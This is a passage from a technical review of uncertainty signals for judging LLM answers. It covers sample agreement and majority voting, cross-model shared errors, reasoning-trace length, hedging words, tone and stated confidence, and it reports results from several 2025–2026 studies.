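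*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) shows that voting among repeated samples can lower the chance of a right answer when a model often repeats the same wrong one. If a model gives the right answer on 30% of runs and one particular wrong answer on 50%, a vote among 64 runs is right only about 3% of the time. On GPQA Diamond, voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen, because the gains on the minority of questions that benefited from voting were larger than the losses on the others.

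Agreement did not distinguish the two kinds of question. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time. At the same level of agreement, Llama's majority answer was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than when agreement was low, but Llama's overall accuracy on this test was barely above chance.

Stronger models make fewer errors, but they can repeat those errors just as consistently. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study in which Zhang and colleagues tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, and both models answered about 90% correctly. The researchers reworded each question without changing its meaning, and 60% of all errors occurred on questions where at least 80% of the answers agreed.

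### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Most of this evidence doesn't show whether reasoning makes repeated errors more or less common. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't answer this, because the two usually also differ in training data and size. Althoubi avoided the problem by running the same weights with reasoning on and off, for Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The study also tested four models from other families. Each model answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, and the Qwen3 models did so in both modes, for a total of 74,944 samples.

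Althoubi's main measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are identical. If a problem has $n$ wrong samples and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$C=\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

A problem might have three right samples and five wrong ones. If the wrong answers split 2-1-1-1, the sum is $2/20$, so $C=0.1$, and the right answer wins by three votes to two over its nearest rival. If all five wrong samples give the same answer, $C=1$ and that answer wins by five votes to three. The model is right equally often in both cases, but agreement is 0.375 when the vote returns the right answer and 0.625 when it returns the wrong one.

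The index rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. The table also gives the share of problems where a vote can go wrong because fewer than half the samples were right. The larger figures for AMC and AIME, two mathematics competitions, come from fewer than 100 problems each.

| Benchmark | Collision, 8B (off → on) | Collision, 32B (off → on) | Vote at risk, 8B (off → on) | Vote at risk, 32B (off → on) |
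|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 | 11.4% → 3.4% | 11.8% → 3.0% |
| AIME | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 | 79.8% → 17.0% | 78.7% → 13.9% |
| AMC | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 | 30.5% → 6.0% | 31.4% → 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 | 47.0% → 33.9% | 38.8% → 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 | 21.4% → 15.0% | 18.6% → 11.4% |

The reasoning mode makes fewer errors, so its index comes from a smaller and harder set of problems. To account for this, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. The index rose in nine of the ten comparisons, and the tenth had too few problems to use. A preference for certain option letters can't explain the result, since both modes share the same weights and see the same options. The individual differences are uncertain, and four of the ten confidence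 intervals in the main comparison include zero. The evidence is the consistent direction of the differences across two sizes of a single model family.

On MATH500, a vote of eight samples removed about the same share of single-sample errors for the four reasoning models (25.0%) as for the others (24.9%), even though more concentrated errors should make voting less useful. Voting raised accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models, compared with 3.5 for the others, because the reasoning models had far fewer errors to correct.

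The two effects in the table explain why these shares are so close. Reasoning made wrong answers coincide more often, which hurts a vote when most answers are wrong. It also reduced the share of problems where most answers were wrong, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Among those problems, when at least one sample was right, the right answer still won 9.8% of votes with reasoning and 14.4% without. The collision index predicts a difference in this direction, but there were too few such problems to be sure of it.

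With reasoning on, an overseer has fewer errors to find, but the remaining ones look more like right answers. Consistent with this, agreement distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly less well with reasoning on. For the 8B model, its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four benchmarks. The 32B model showed the same pattern.

This seems to contradict Welch and colleagues, who found that reasoning usually made agreement a better signal. The two studies probably differ because "no reasoning" meant different things in each. Welch and colleagues' models answered directly in a few tokens, whereas Althoubi's models with reasoning switched off still wrote about 1,400 tokens per problem, enough for a fair amount of working. Del and colleagues also found that agreement was a markedly weaker signal when gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length than when it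 reasoned briefly, at equal token budgets. Some written working appears to make agreement informative, but a great deal of it appears to make the runs converge on the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct. No study has tested this by varying the amount of reasoning from none to very long.

Training may be one cause of the convergence. Developers commonly train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards a single correct answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues argue in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) that this pushes a model towards one dominant answer and suppresses plausible alternatives. Training can't fully explain Althoubi's results, though, because both modes had the same training. Reasoning also can't explain every failure of agreement. Althoubi suggests that concentrated errors explain Bahuguna's results, but Bahuguna's two models were not reasoning models,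 so something other than reasoning must have concentrated their errors.

### The guessing ceiling

On multiple-choice questions, even a very good signal can have a low AUROC, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi derived a ceiling for this effect. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction $K$ of the questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing right. Its accuracy is $a=K+(1-K)c$, which gives

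$$K=\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

Of the right answers, a fraction $K/a$ come from knowledge and the other $(1-K)c/a$ from luck. The best possible signal ranks every known answer above every wrong one. It can't separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so it gets those comparisons right only half the time. The highest attainable AUROC is therefore

$$\text{ceiling}=\frac{K}{a}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)c}{a}$$

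Gemma 3 12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA Diamond, where $c=0.25$. This gives $K=0.181$, so 47% of its right answers came from knowledge and 53% from luck, and the AUROC ceiling is $0.470+0.265=0.735$. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605, which looks less poor against this ceiling than against 1. The ceiling explains less of the gap between the AUROC and 1 when a model is more accurate. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, the ceiling was 0.902, but agreement had an AUROC of only 0.742.

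All 16 pairings of model and multiple-choice benchmark in the study stayed below their ceilings. However, the ceiling formula assumes that a model never does worse than chance on a question. If a model consistently picks the same wrong option, its errors aren't random, and a signal that detected them could exceed the ceiling. Agreement can't detect them, because it gives them a high score.

The ceiling also makes AUROC hard to compare across answer formats. When the answer can be any number, lucky guesses are rare, so the ceiling is close to 1.

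### Weighting the votes

A plain majority vote counts every run equally. Althoubi tested seven methods that instead give more weight to runs that seem more confident, and none significantly beat a plain majority in any of 280 tests after correction for multiple testing. Before correction, five of the tests reached the 5% significance level, fewer than the 14 expected by chance alone.

The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time, so weighting could rarely help. When they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases.

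One of Bahuguna's experiments suggests why. It measured, for each sample from Qwen2.5-7B, the margin by which the model preferred its chosen option to the next best. Over the whole benchmark, 82% of right samples and 76% of wrong ones had a margin above 10 nats, so the margin carried a little information about which questions the model had got right. Among samples for the same question, the margins of right and wrong ones did not detectably differ. A weighted vote compares only samples for the same question, so it gains nothing from a signal that differs only between questions.

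A signal that separates right from wrong answers to the same question would have to use the reasoning trace. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study in which Iwase and colleagues cut traces partway and had the model complete them again. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the model reproduced its original answer more often when that answer was right than when it was wrong. The AUROC within a problem ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. This method also measures agreement, but from partway through a trace, and it requires a model whose reasoning the user can edit and resume.

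### How many samples, and at what cost

Small samples give a coarse and biased signal. With two samples, agreement is either 0.5 or 1. With three samples on an evenly split two-way question, it can't fall below 0.67 and averages 0.75, although the true share is 0.5. An overseer therefore can't reuse a threshold set for one value of $k$ at another. Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that differs from its usual answer on 20% of its runs will still give that answer on all of eight runs about 17% of the time.

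Del and colleagues measured how the AUROC of agreement grows with the number of samples, averaged over three reasoning models:

| Tasks | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Humanities | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |

Most of the gain from extra samples comes by the fifth. Adding a different signal helped more than adding samples. Averaging the agreement between two samples with the model's stated confidence reached 0.842 in mathematics, better than agreement among eight samples alone. This is consistent with the failure of weighted votes, which choose among answers to the same question, because Del and colleagues ranked answers to different questions.

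Drawing more samples cannot fix errors that the model makes consistently. As $k$ grows, agreement converges to the probability of the model's most likely answer. This probability may be close to 1 even when the answer is wrong.

Althoubi's Qwen3 models used an average of 6,324 tokens per problem with reasoning on, 4.5 times as many as with it off, so sampling eight answers to one question would take about 50,000 tokens. Welch and colleagues point out that the runs are independent, so a system can do them in parallel and the user need not wait eight times as long. Running them in parallel does not reduce the total number of tokens. Bahuguna tried to repeat the voting experiment with three reasoning models on a hosted service but had to abandon all three. One was not available there, and another could not finish a single answer within 4,096 tokens.

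In a simulation on Ding's samples, stopping once the answers had reached a consensus reduced the number of samples per question from 50 to 19.8, with the same error rate. An overseer can reduce sampling further by resampling only the answers that matter most, since one sample is enough for the rest if nobody plans to act on their agreement scores.

### Long answers, open questions and systems that already vote

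Agreement works best when the answer is short and only one answer is correct. Two long reports on the same subject will almost never make exactly the same claims. If each of 20 independent claims comes out the same in 95% of pairs of samples, the whole reports match in only 36% of pairs. Semantic entropy over whole reports would then be high for nearly every question, and the overseer would learn little from it. The usual remedy is to check smaller pieces, for example by testing whether other samples support each sentence. This can identify which sentences need checking, but it adds many comparisons and still misses errors that every sample repeats.

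Samples can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. Nan and colleagues asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some samples named Robert Borden, who held office until July of that year, and others named Arthur Meighen, who succeeded him. Both answers are defensible. When Nan and colleagues clarified questions of this type, the uncertainty dropped sharply, but clarification did little when the model lacked the relevant knowledge. An overseer can use the same test to decide whether to check an answer or ask the questioner what they meant.

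Other tasks have several right answers. Puri and colleagues use medical cases in which several diagnoses fit the symptoms, and programming tasks that different algorithms solve equally well. Low agreement is appropriate on these tasks, and high agreement may mean the model has ignored valid alternatives. For code, comparing the programs' behavior on a set of test inputs makes more sense than comparing their text.

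Agreement between samples is also harder to interpret when a product votes internally. Suppose a system answers the 60/40 question by majority vote over several hidden runs, and an overseer samples the system eight times. If each answer comes from a single run, all eight will match about 2% of the time. With nine hidden runs per answer, they will match 8% of the time, and with 101, more than 80%. Agreement rises because the vote hides disagreement between runs, while the chance that A is correct stays the same.

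This follows from arithmetic, and real systems may select or merge their runs in other ways. But an overseer who can't see the number of hidden runs can't tell what a given level of agreement means without working it out from answers already marked right or wrong. A provider could solve this problem by reporting how the internal vote split. A single reasoning run raises a milder version of the problem because, as Del and colleagues note, the model may consider and discard several answers before settling on one.

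### Agreement between different models

If a model repeats its own mistakes, a different model might not share them. How much this helps depends on how often both are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simple case in which two models judge whether a given claim is true. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, both accept the same false claim at the rate

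$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both err on 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 2.9%, almost six times as much.

Choosing the second model from a different developer, a common suggestion, made only a small difference to shared errors when Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families. They used probes to read each model's judgement from its activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example above, that would cut shared errors from 2.9% to 2.2%, while halving the second model's error rate to 2.5% would cut them to 1.9%. In the measured results, models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for models from different families.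 With another type of probe, the rate was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which models are paired matters much more than whether they come from different families.

Studies of generated answers differ on how often two models make the same error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Ding found much more overlap on GPQA. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong, about twice the rate expected by chance.

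The two figures are closer than they look. Tan and colleagues counted all of one model's repeated errors, including those where the other model was right, while Ding counted only questions that both models missed. GPT-4.1 was wrong on about half of the 46 questions in the comparison, so Sonnet gave the same wrong answer on roughly two in five of those. The remaining gap may come from the format, since a four-option question has only three wrong answers and question writers make them tempting.

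Adding more models brings diminishing returns. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models provided about as much independent information as two votes. They also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The overseer asks two models, in separate queries, about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check can't catch two models that accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones would be.

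A second model can also be useful without producing its own answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the first model's answer is under a second model. On MMLU, this measure separated right from wrong answers better than the first model's own entropy in 12 of 15 model pairs. It takes one pass through the second model, which is far less compute than sampling eight reasoning traces. If the second model is given only the question and the answer, the first model's trace can't inflate the answer's probability, but a misconception that both models share still will.

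## Length, hedging and other features of the reasoning text

Sampling a question again or consulting a second model takes extra computation. A single run already produces a reasoning trace, and features of that text might separate right answers from wrong ones without more computation. Length is the simplest of these features, and the only one an overseer can use when a provider hides the text but reports the number of reasoning tokens, as OpenAI does.

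### Why a long trace may signal trouble

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treats reasoning as a series of attempts. A problem needs $K$ successful steps, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. A model that stops after $K$ successes makes $K/p$ attempts on average, which is 5 for $K=4$ and $p=0.8$ but 30 for $K=12$ and $p=0.4$. A long trace therefore suggests that the problem needs many steps or that the model's attempts often fail. Either makes a wrong answer more likely, because real models also run into token limits and mistake failed steps for successful ones.

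The relationship weakens if the model also writes steps that make no progress, such as restating the problem or re-checking a settled result. Developers often reward a model for a right final answer regardless of length, which doesn't penalize these steps. Zhai and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, no strategy with a finite expected length is optimal under such a reward, because another attempt can only raise the chance of success.

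Such idle text is common. Like Min and colleagues, they cut traces short and made the model answer at once. QwQ-32B wrote 46 steps on average for a correct answer on MATH-500, yet in more than half of these traces the first step was enough. (Some of the questions may be easy enough to answer with no reasoning at all.)

Length can also grow for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small model from scratch to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a search algorithm, so they knew exactly how much work each maze required. On mazes like those in the training data, trace length roughly followed the required work. The relationship vanished on some mazes that were built differently. On empty grids with no walls, the easiest problems, the model solved only 5 of 100 and sometimes kept writing up to the 32,000-token limit. Length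 in these cases seems to have reflected how unfamiliar the problem was. An overseer may well want a warning about unfamiliar problems, but a long trace doesn't show that a problem was hard.

### Length with and without reasoning training

In October 2025, Devic and colleagues reported that trace length is a useful confidence signal in reasoning models when shorter traces are ranked as more likely to be correct. According to Althoubi, they measured AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models on ten knowledge and multiple-choice benchmarks. They concluded that reasoning training changes how length relates to correctness.

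Althoubi disagrees, based on the study that ran Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. The table gives the AUROC of length for all eight models in that study. The last column pools the other four benchmarks and is the MATH-500 figure minus the drop Althoubi reports.

| Model | Reasoning | MATH-500 | Other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | on | 0.868 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 0.865 | 0.754 |
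| Olmo-3-Think-7B | on | 0.897 | 0.736 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | on | 0.857 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 0.838 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 0.854 | 0.727 |
| Gemma 3 12B | no reasoning training | 0.893 | 0.713 |
| Gemma 3 27B | no reasoning training | 0.929 | 0.709 |

On MATH-500, length worked best in Gemma 3 27B, which had no reasoning training. The averages with and without reasoning were almost equal (0.872 and 0.878). So length can be a strong signal without reasoning training. Althoubi had predicted the opposite in writing before running the analysis.

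Althoubi attributes the conflict to answer format. Length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, where traces vary a lot with difficulty, and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Every figure from Devic and colleagues falls within the multiple-choice range. Answer format therefore explains why their figures are lower than Althoubi's, but not why reasoning models did better than base models within their own study. The last column of the table also gives their result some support, because all four models that reasoned did better than all four that did not, though by small margins.

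Length may signal uncertainty wherever it varies with difficulty. It seems to vary this way on open-ended mathematics in almost any model, and reasoning training may make it do so on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi's data isn't enough to test this, because all the open-ended questions are mathematical, so the effect of format can't be separated from the effect of subject.

Length weakened as an uncertainty signal outside MATH-500 in all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. In six of them, it weakened more than agreement, a probe or log probability did. Lengths from different tasks also have no common scale. Qwen3-8B averaged 4,896 tokens on MMLU-Pro and 16,058 on AIME, so a 10,000-token trace is long for MMLU-Pro but short for AIME. An overseer should compare a token count only with counts from the same model, at the same reasoning setting, on the same kind of question.

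Some of length's success is also trivial, because runs that hit the token limit are very long and usually wrong. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B gave no answer in 7.8% of its AIME runs, and these made up 28% of its errors there. An overseer can notice a missing answer without an uncertainty signal. On MATH-500, missing answers made up only about a tenth of errors, so they can't explain the strong results on that benchmark.

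### Models whose long traces are usually right

In May 2026, Zhai and colleagues reported that the link between length and failure depends on the model. They sorted each model's 450 traces on MATH-500 problems into tenths by length and computed the accuracy of each tenth.

| Model | Shortest tenth | Fifth tenth | Ninth tenth | Longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 84% | 62% | 44% |
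| R1-Distill-7B | 84% | 87% | 51% | 24% |
| QwQ-32B | 84% | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93% | 76% | 69% | 84% |

Accuracy drops sharply among the longest traces of DeepSeek-R1 and of the small model trained on its traces. Zhai and colleagues interpret an unusually long trace from either one as a sign that the model is having difficulty. The other two models write long traces by default, and on this interpretation their longest ones mostly contain harmless extra checking.

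The contrast is probably less clear-cut than that. Qwen3's accuracy was above 93% in the two shortest tenths of its traces and between 69% and 76% in the fifth to ninth, so length did help predict accuracy until accuracy rebounded in the longest tenth. Each tenth holds only 45 traces, so part of the rebound could be chance.

The token limit raises another doubt. Zhai and colleagues give it as 8,192 tokens, but the longest tenth of Qwen3's traces averaged 8,898 words, which would not fit. The longest tenth averaged about 4,500 and 4,700 words for the two DeepSeek models. If the limit cut off only the DeepSeek traces, some of their collapse is due to truncation rather than the difficulty of the problems. Althoubi used a limit of 32,768 tokens and found a strong length signal on MATH-500 in both Qwen3 models. As with log probability, an overseer would have to test length on graded answers from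 the same model.

### Hedging words

In some models, the number of hedging words in the reasoning trace, such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps", predicts errors. When Althoubi ranked Qwen3-8B's answers on MATH-500 by how few hedging words the trace contained, the AUROC was 0.807. But a longer trace contains more of every common word, so the count might predict errors only because it tracks length.

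To test this, Althoubi removed the part of the count that length can predict. The method ranks all traces by hedging count and, separately, by length. It then fits a straight line that predicts a trace's hedging rank $h_i$ from its length rank $\ell_i$, and keeps only the prediction error:

$$e_i=h_i-(\alpha+\beta\,\ell_i)$$

Suppose there are 1,000 traces and the slope $\beta$ is 0.9. A trace at rank 900 for length has a predicted hedging rank of 860. If its actual rank is 870, its residual is only 10, so it contains about as much hedging as expected for its length. A trace at rank 300 for length has a predicted hedging rank of 320. If its actual rank is 500, its residual is 180, so it contains far more hedging than its length explains. If hedging predicted errors independently of length, traces like this one would be wrong more often. Because the method uses ranks, it can handle a curved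 relationship, as long as hedging keeps rising with length.

After this correction, the AUROC for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.807 to 0.474, slightly below chance. A cruder correction, dividing the count by trace length, lowered it to 0.611. The results differ because a rate can still vary with length, for example if a model hedges more densely in the later parts of long traces.

The residual method can also overcorrect. For Gemma 3 12B, it moved the AUROC from 0.467 to 0.148, probably because the model rarely hedges and most traces therefore have the same hedge count. Subtracting the count predicted from length then leaves mainly length, with its sign reversed. Taken at face value, the 0.148 would mean that unusually heavy hedging is strong evidence of a right answer. The raw count was already no better than chance for this model, although length alone had an AUROC of 0.893.

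Althoubi's combination of six signals is consistent with the Qwen3-8B result. With length and agreement included, the hedging count got a weight close to zero in seven of the eight models. Devic and colleagues found that counting a few common words at which reasoning can branch worked about as well as length, and Althoubi suggests that this count was also a proxy for length. If so, an overseer who has the token count but not the text loses little by being unable to count hedges.

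### How sure each step sounds

Counting words ignores what they mean in context. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rate from 0 to 1 how assertive each step of a trace sounds. A statement containing "probably" scores around 0.69. The ratings correlated at 0.88 with human judgements of short hedged statements but only at 0.63 for longer passages, so they are a somewhat noisy measure of assertiveness.

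Their question was whether tone matches the model's internal confidence, which is different from whether the answer is right. They compared tone with three internal estimates:

- The token-based estimate is a version of DeepConf's confidence score, averaged over the step.
- The hidden-state estimate combines token probabilities according to how strongly the model's activations link a step to the one before it, and it carries some confidence forward from earlier steps.
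- The sampling-based estimate restarts the model just before the step, draws ten continuations and takes the share that are consistent with the original step. It covers at most 20 steps per trace.

The study covered seven models and five datasets: competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (SuperGPQA), very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam), legal reasoning (LegalBench), and short mysteries and puzzles (MuSR). The main comparison across all five datasets includes only two of the models, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

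The match between a step's tone $D$ and its internal confidence $C$ is $1-|D-C|$. Averaged over datasets, the two models scored between 0.73 and 0.78 with the token-based and hidden-state estimates of confidence, and about 0.67 with the sampling-based one. Gani and colleagues call this match moderate, which may overstate it, because two unrelated numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 would score 0.67 on average.

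Across whole traces, tone had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the token-based estimate and 0.10 with the sampling-based estimate. For individual steps, the correlations were 0.45 with the token-based estimate, 0.21 with the hidden-state estimate and 0.16 with the sampling-based estimate. The correlation with the token-based estimate may be high partly because hesitant wording itself lowers token confidence, whatever the model's chance of being right. A step that begins "wait, maybe", for example, leaves many possible continuations.

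One of their examples shows how widely the signals can disagree. In a MuSR story, Emily moves a logbook from the passenger cabin to the cockpit dashboard while Charles isn't there, and the models are asked where Charles would look for it. QwQ-32B wrote three steps and wrongly chose the dashboard. The distilled DeepSeek model wrote 147 steps and correctly chose the cabin. Their tone scores were nearly the same (0.67 and 0.70), but the sampling-based estimate was 1.00 for the wrong answer and 0.54 for the right one. Trace length would also have misled an overseer.

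Tone also tracked accuracy poorly across datasets. The distilled DeepSeek model got 76% of LegalBench questions right and 6% of Humanity's Last Exam questions right, but its average tone was almost the same on both, at 0.67 and 0.68 respectively. A reader could not have guessed from the average tone which set of answers was nearly all wrong. These averages don't show how well tone separates right from wrong answers within a dataset.

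### Hesitant wording without lower confidence

Gani and colleagues tested how reasoning training changes tone by comparing two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the change from the ordinary version to the reasoning version.

| Model and dataset | Tone | Hidden-state estimate | Token-based estimate |
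|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AIME | 0.793 → 0.634 | 0.882 → 0.881 | 0.775 → 0.842 |
| Llama, SuperGPQA | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.739 → 0.787 |
| Qwen, AIME | 0.974 → 0.750 | 0.943 → 0.927 | 0.964 → 0.874 |
| Qwen, SuperGPQA | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.909 → 0.822 |

After training, both models sounded much more hesitant, while the hidden-state estimate of confidence barely moved or rose. The token-based estimate rose for Llama and fell for Qwen, though by much less than Qwen's tone changed. The claim that training left internal confidence intact therefore holds fully for Llama but only mostly for Qwen. The comparison did not include the sampling-based estimate.

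These models learned by imitating another model's traces, and they may simply have copied its habit of writing "wait" and "let me check". Reinforcement learning might have a different effect. Imitation also doesn't always make a model sound more hesitant. Gani and colleagues compared the distilled DeepSeek model with Qwen3-8B, which has the same base model. The distilled model was more assertive and had lower token-based confidence, so its tone matched its token-based confidence better.

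Prompts that told the models to make their traces express their real confidence often improved accuracy, but on every estimate they had almost no effect on how well the trace's tone matched the model's internal confidence.

### Counting tokens on which two models disagree

*Probability is Not Enough* (September 2026) ignores the wording and uses the trace as a text for two models to read. At each token, both compute a probability distribution $P$ or $Q$ for what should come next. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart these are, with $H$ as the entropy:

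$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right)-\tfrac{1}{2}H(P)-\tfrac{1}{2}H(Q)$$

The divergence, measured in bits, ranges from 0 to 1. If one model is certain that the next token is "12" and the other is certain that it is "15", the divergence is 1. If both split evenly between "12" and "15", it is 0, because they are equally unsure but agree on the probabilities. A token counts as divergent when the value exceeds a threshold, which the study set between 0.50 and 0.85 depending on the model family. With $m$ divergent tokens, the confidence is $0.95-0.09m$, with a minimum of 0.05 when $m$ is ten or more.

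The two models that read the trace can be the model that wrote it and a smaller one from the same family. If the probabilities of the model that wrote the trace are unavailable, two other models can read it instead, as two small Qwen2.5 models did for DeepSeek-V3.2. Both versions need the full trace.

Across eight models and four mathematics benchmarks, the count had an average ECE of 13.0%, compared with 32.7% to 42.4% for three standard scores that average probabilities or entropy over the whole trace. Much of this gap comes from the test, because the study computed ECE on sets balanced to contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On such a set, a signal that gave every answer 0.5 would have an ECE of zero, while a score that is nearly always above 0.9 has a very high ECE. Gemma 3 27B got 89% of its MATH-500 answers right, so high scores would have been much closer to its actual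 accuracy on the full set.

The gain is smaller in the ranking results, which balancing affects far less. The count had an average AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.727 to 0.738 for the standard scores. Combining it with the trace's average token probability raised the average to 0.808. A separate model trained to grade reasoning steps reached 0.904.

Longer traces offer more chances to disagree, so the count could be another stand-in for length. When the study divided the count by the number of reasoning tokens, accuracy still fell, from at least 97% in the tenth of traces with the lowest rate to about 50% in the tenth with the highest. This is good evidence that the count doesn't only reflect length. However, the check covered only one model without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B, on one benchmark, MATH-500. It also corrected for length by division, which left hedging with an AUROC of 0.611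 when the residual method left no signal. It is still unknown how much the count adds beyond length in a reasoning model.

### Reading a trace that sounds careful

A self-questioning tone is very weak evidence that a model deliberated, although users often read long, self-questioning traces that way. The model may have learned hesitant wording from other traces, and a passage that begins with "wait" often re-checks an answer the model has already settled on. A trace that is longer than the same model usually produces on similar questions is a modest reason to check the answer rather than trust it.

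The specific doubts in a trace are more useful than how doubtful it sounds, because a reader can look into them. In one of Gani and colleagues' legal examples, QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence overruled an earlier holding. In its trace, the model noted that the details of the earlier case were missing, which made any answer speculative. The final answer left out most of that doubt and gave a confident legal explanation. It was correct, but a reviewer who read only the answer would not have known to look up the earlier case.

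## The confidence a model states

An overseer who can see neither the reasoning trace nor the token probabilities can still ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. But the reply depends on how the overseer asks, and a model that writes "90%" may not have an internal estimate near 0.9.

### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to prompt the model for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. Another common method is to have it choose from a scale of phrases. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used ten classes, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Researchers usually treat each class as the midpoint of its range. The top class then counts as 0.95, so this scale can't identify answers with a 99% chance of being right.

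Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, also asked models for their five best guesses with a confidence for each, because naming rival answers may improve the confidence estimate for the first. In another version of the prompt, the model broke the problem into steps and gave a confidence for each one.

An overseer can also ask the model to assess an answer it has already given. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) did this in a second turn of the same conversation. Mei and colleagues instead gave the reasoning trace to a fresh session of the same model, which had to rate the original answer and could not replace it. They tried a neutral request, a request to look for flaws, and a version of the second request that omitted the confidence the model had first stated.

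Studies also differ in when they ask for confidence. Yoon and colleagues asked for the answer and the confidence in a single response. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked for confidence in a separate call that showed the model the question, its answer and, for reasoning models, the trace. With a separate call, the request for a rating can't influence the answer.

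### How far the wording moves the number

Small changes in format have small effects on average. When Zeng and colleagues asked for a probability from 0 to 1 instead of a percentage, the ECE changed by at most 0.081 across 48 model-benchmark pairs. Mei and colleagues found that elaborate prompts did not work significantly better than the plain one for reasoning models, probably because these models reason at length with or without instructions to do so.

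A second turn had larger effects, sometimes improving calibration and sometimes worsening it. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen2.5-14B from 0.760 to 0.422 on AIME, a mathematics competition. It raised the ECE of DeepSeek-R1 from 0.324 to 0.551 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

Averages also don't show how the rating format affects individual answers. Kumaran asked four models that were not reasoning to rate the same answers on both the scale of phrases and the scale from 0 to 100. The rank correlation between the two ratings ranged from 0.03 to 0.51, so the format strongly influenced which answers looked doubtful. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, Gemma 4 31B gave 100 in 292 of 296 valid replies. Those numbers are useless for ranking, but the same model's phrases had an AUROC of 0.637. For Qwen3 235B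 on SimpleQA, the number was the better signal (0.629 against 0.557). An overseer should therefore settle on one format and test it on graded answers from the model in question.

The second look at the trace had mixed effects on calibration. Averaged over three models, the neutral request slightly increased calibration error, while the requests to look for flaws reduced it, especially on SimpleQA. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 became less overconfident. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. A request to look for flaws may simply lower ratings, which improves calibration wherever they were too high. Mei and colleagues measured calibration but not ranking, so their results don't show whether a second look lowers confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones.

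### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

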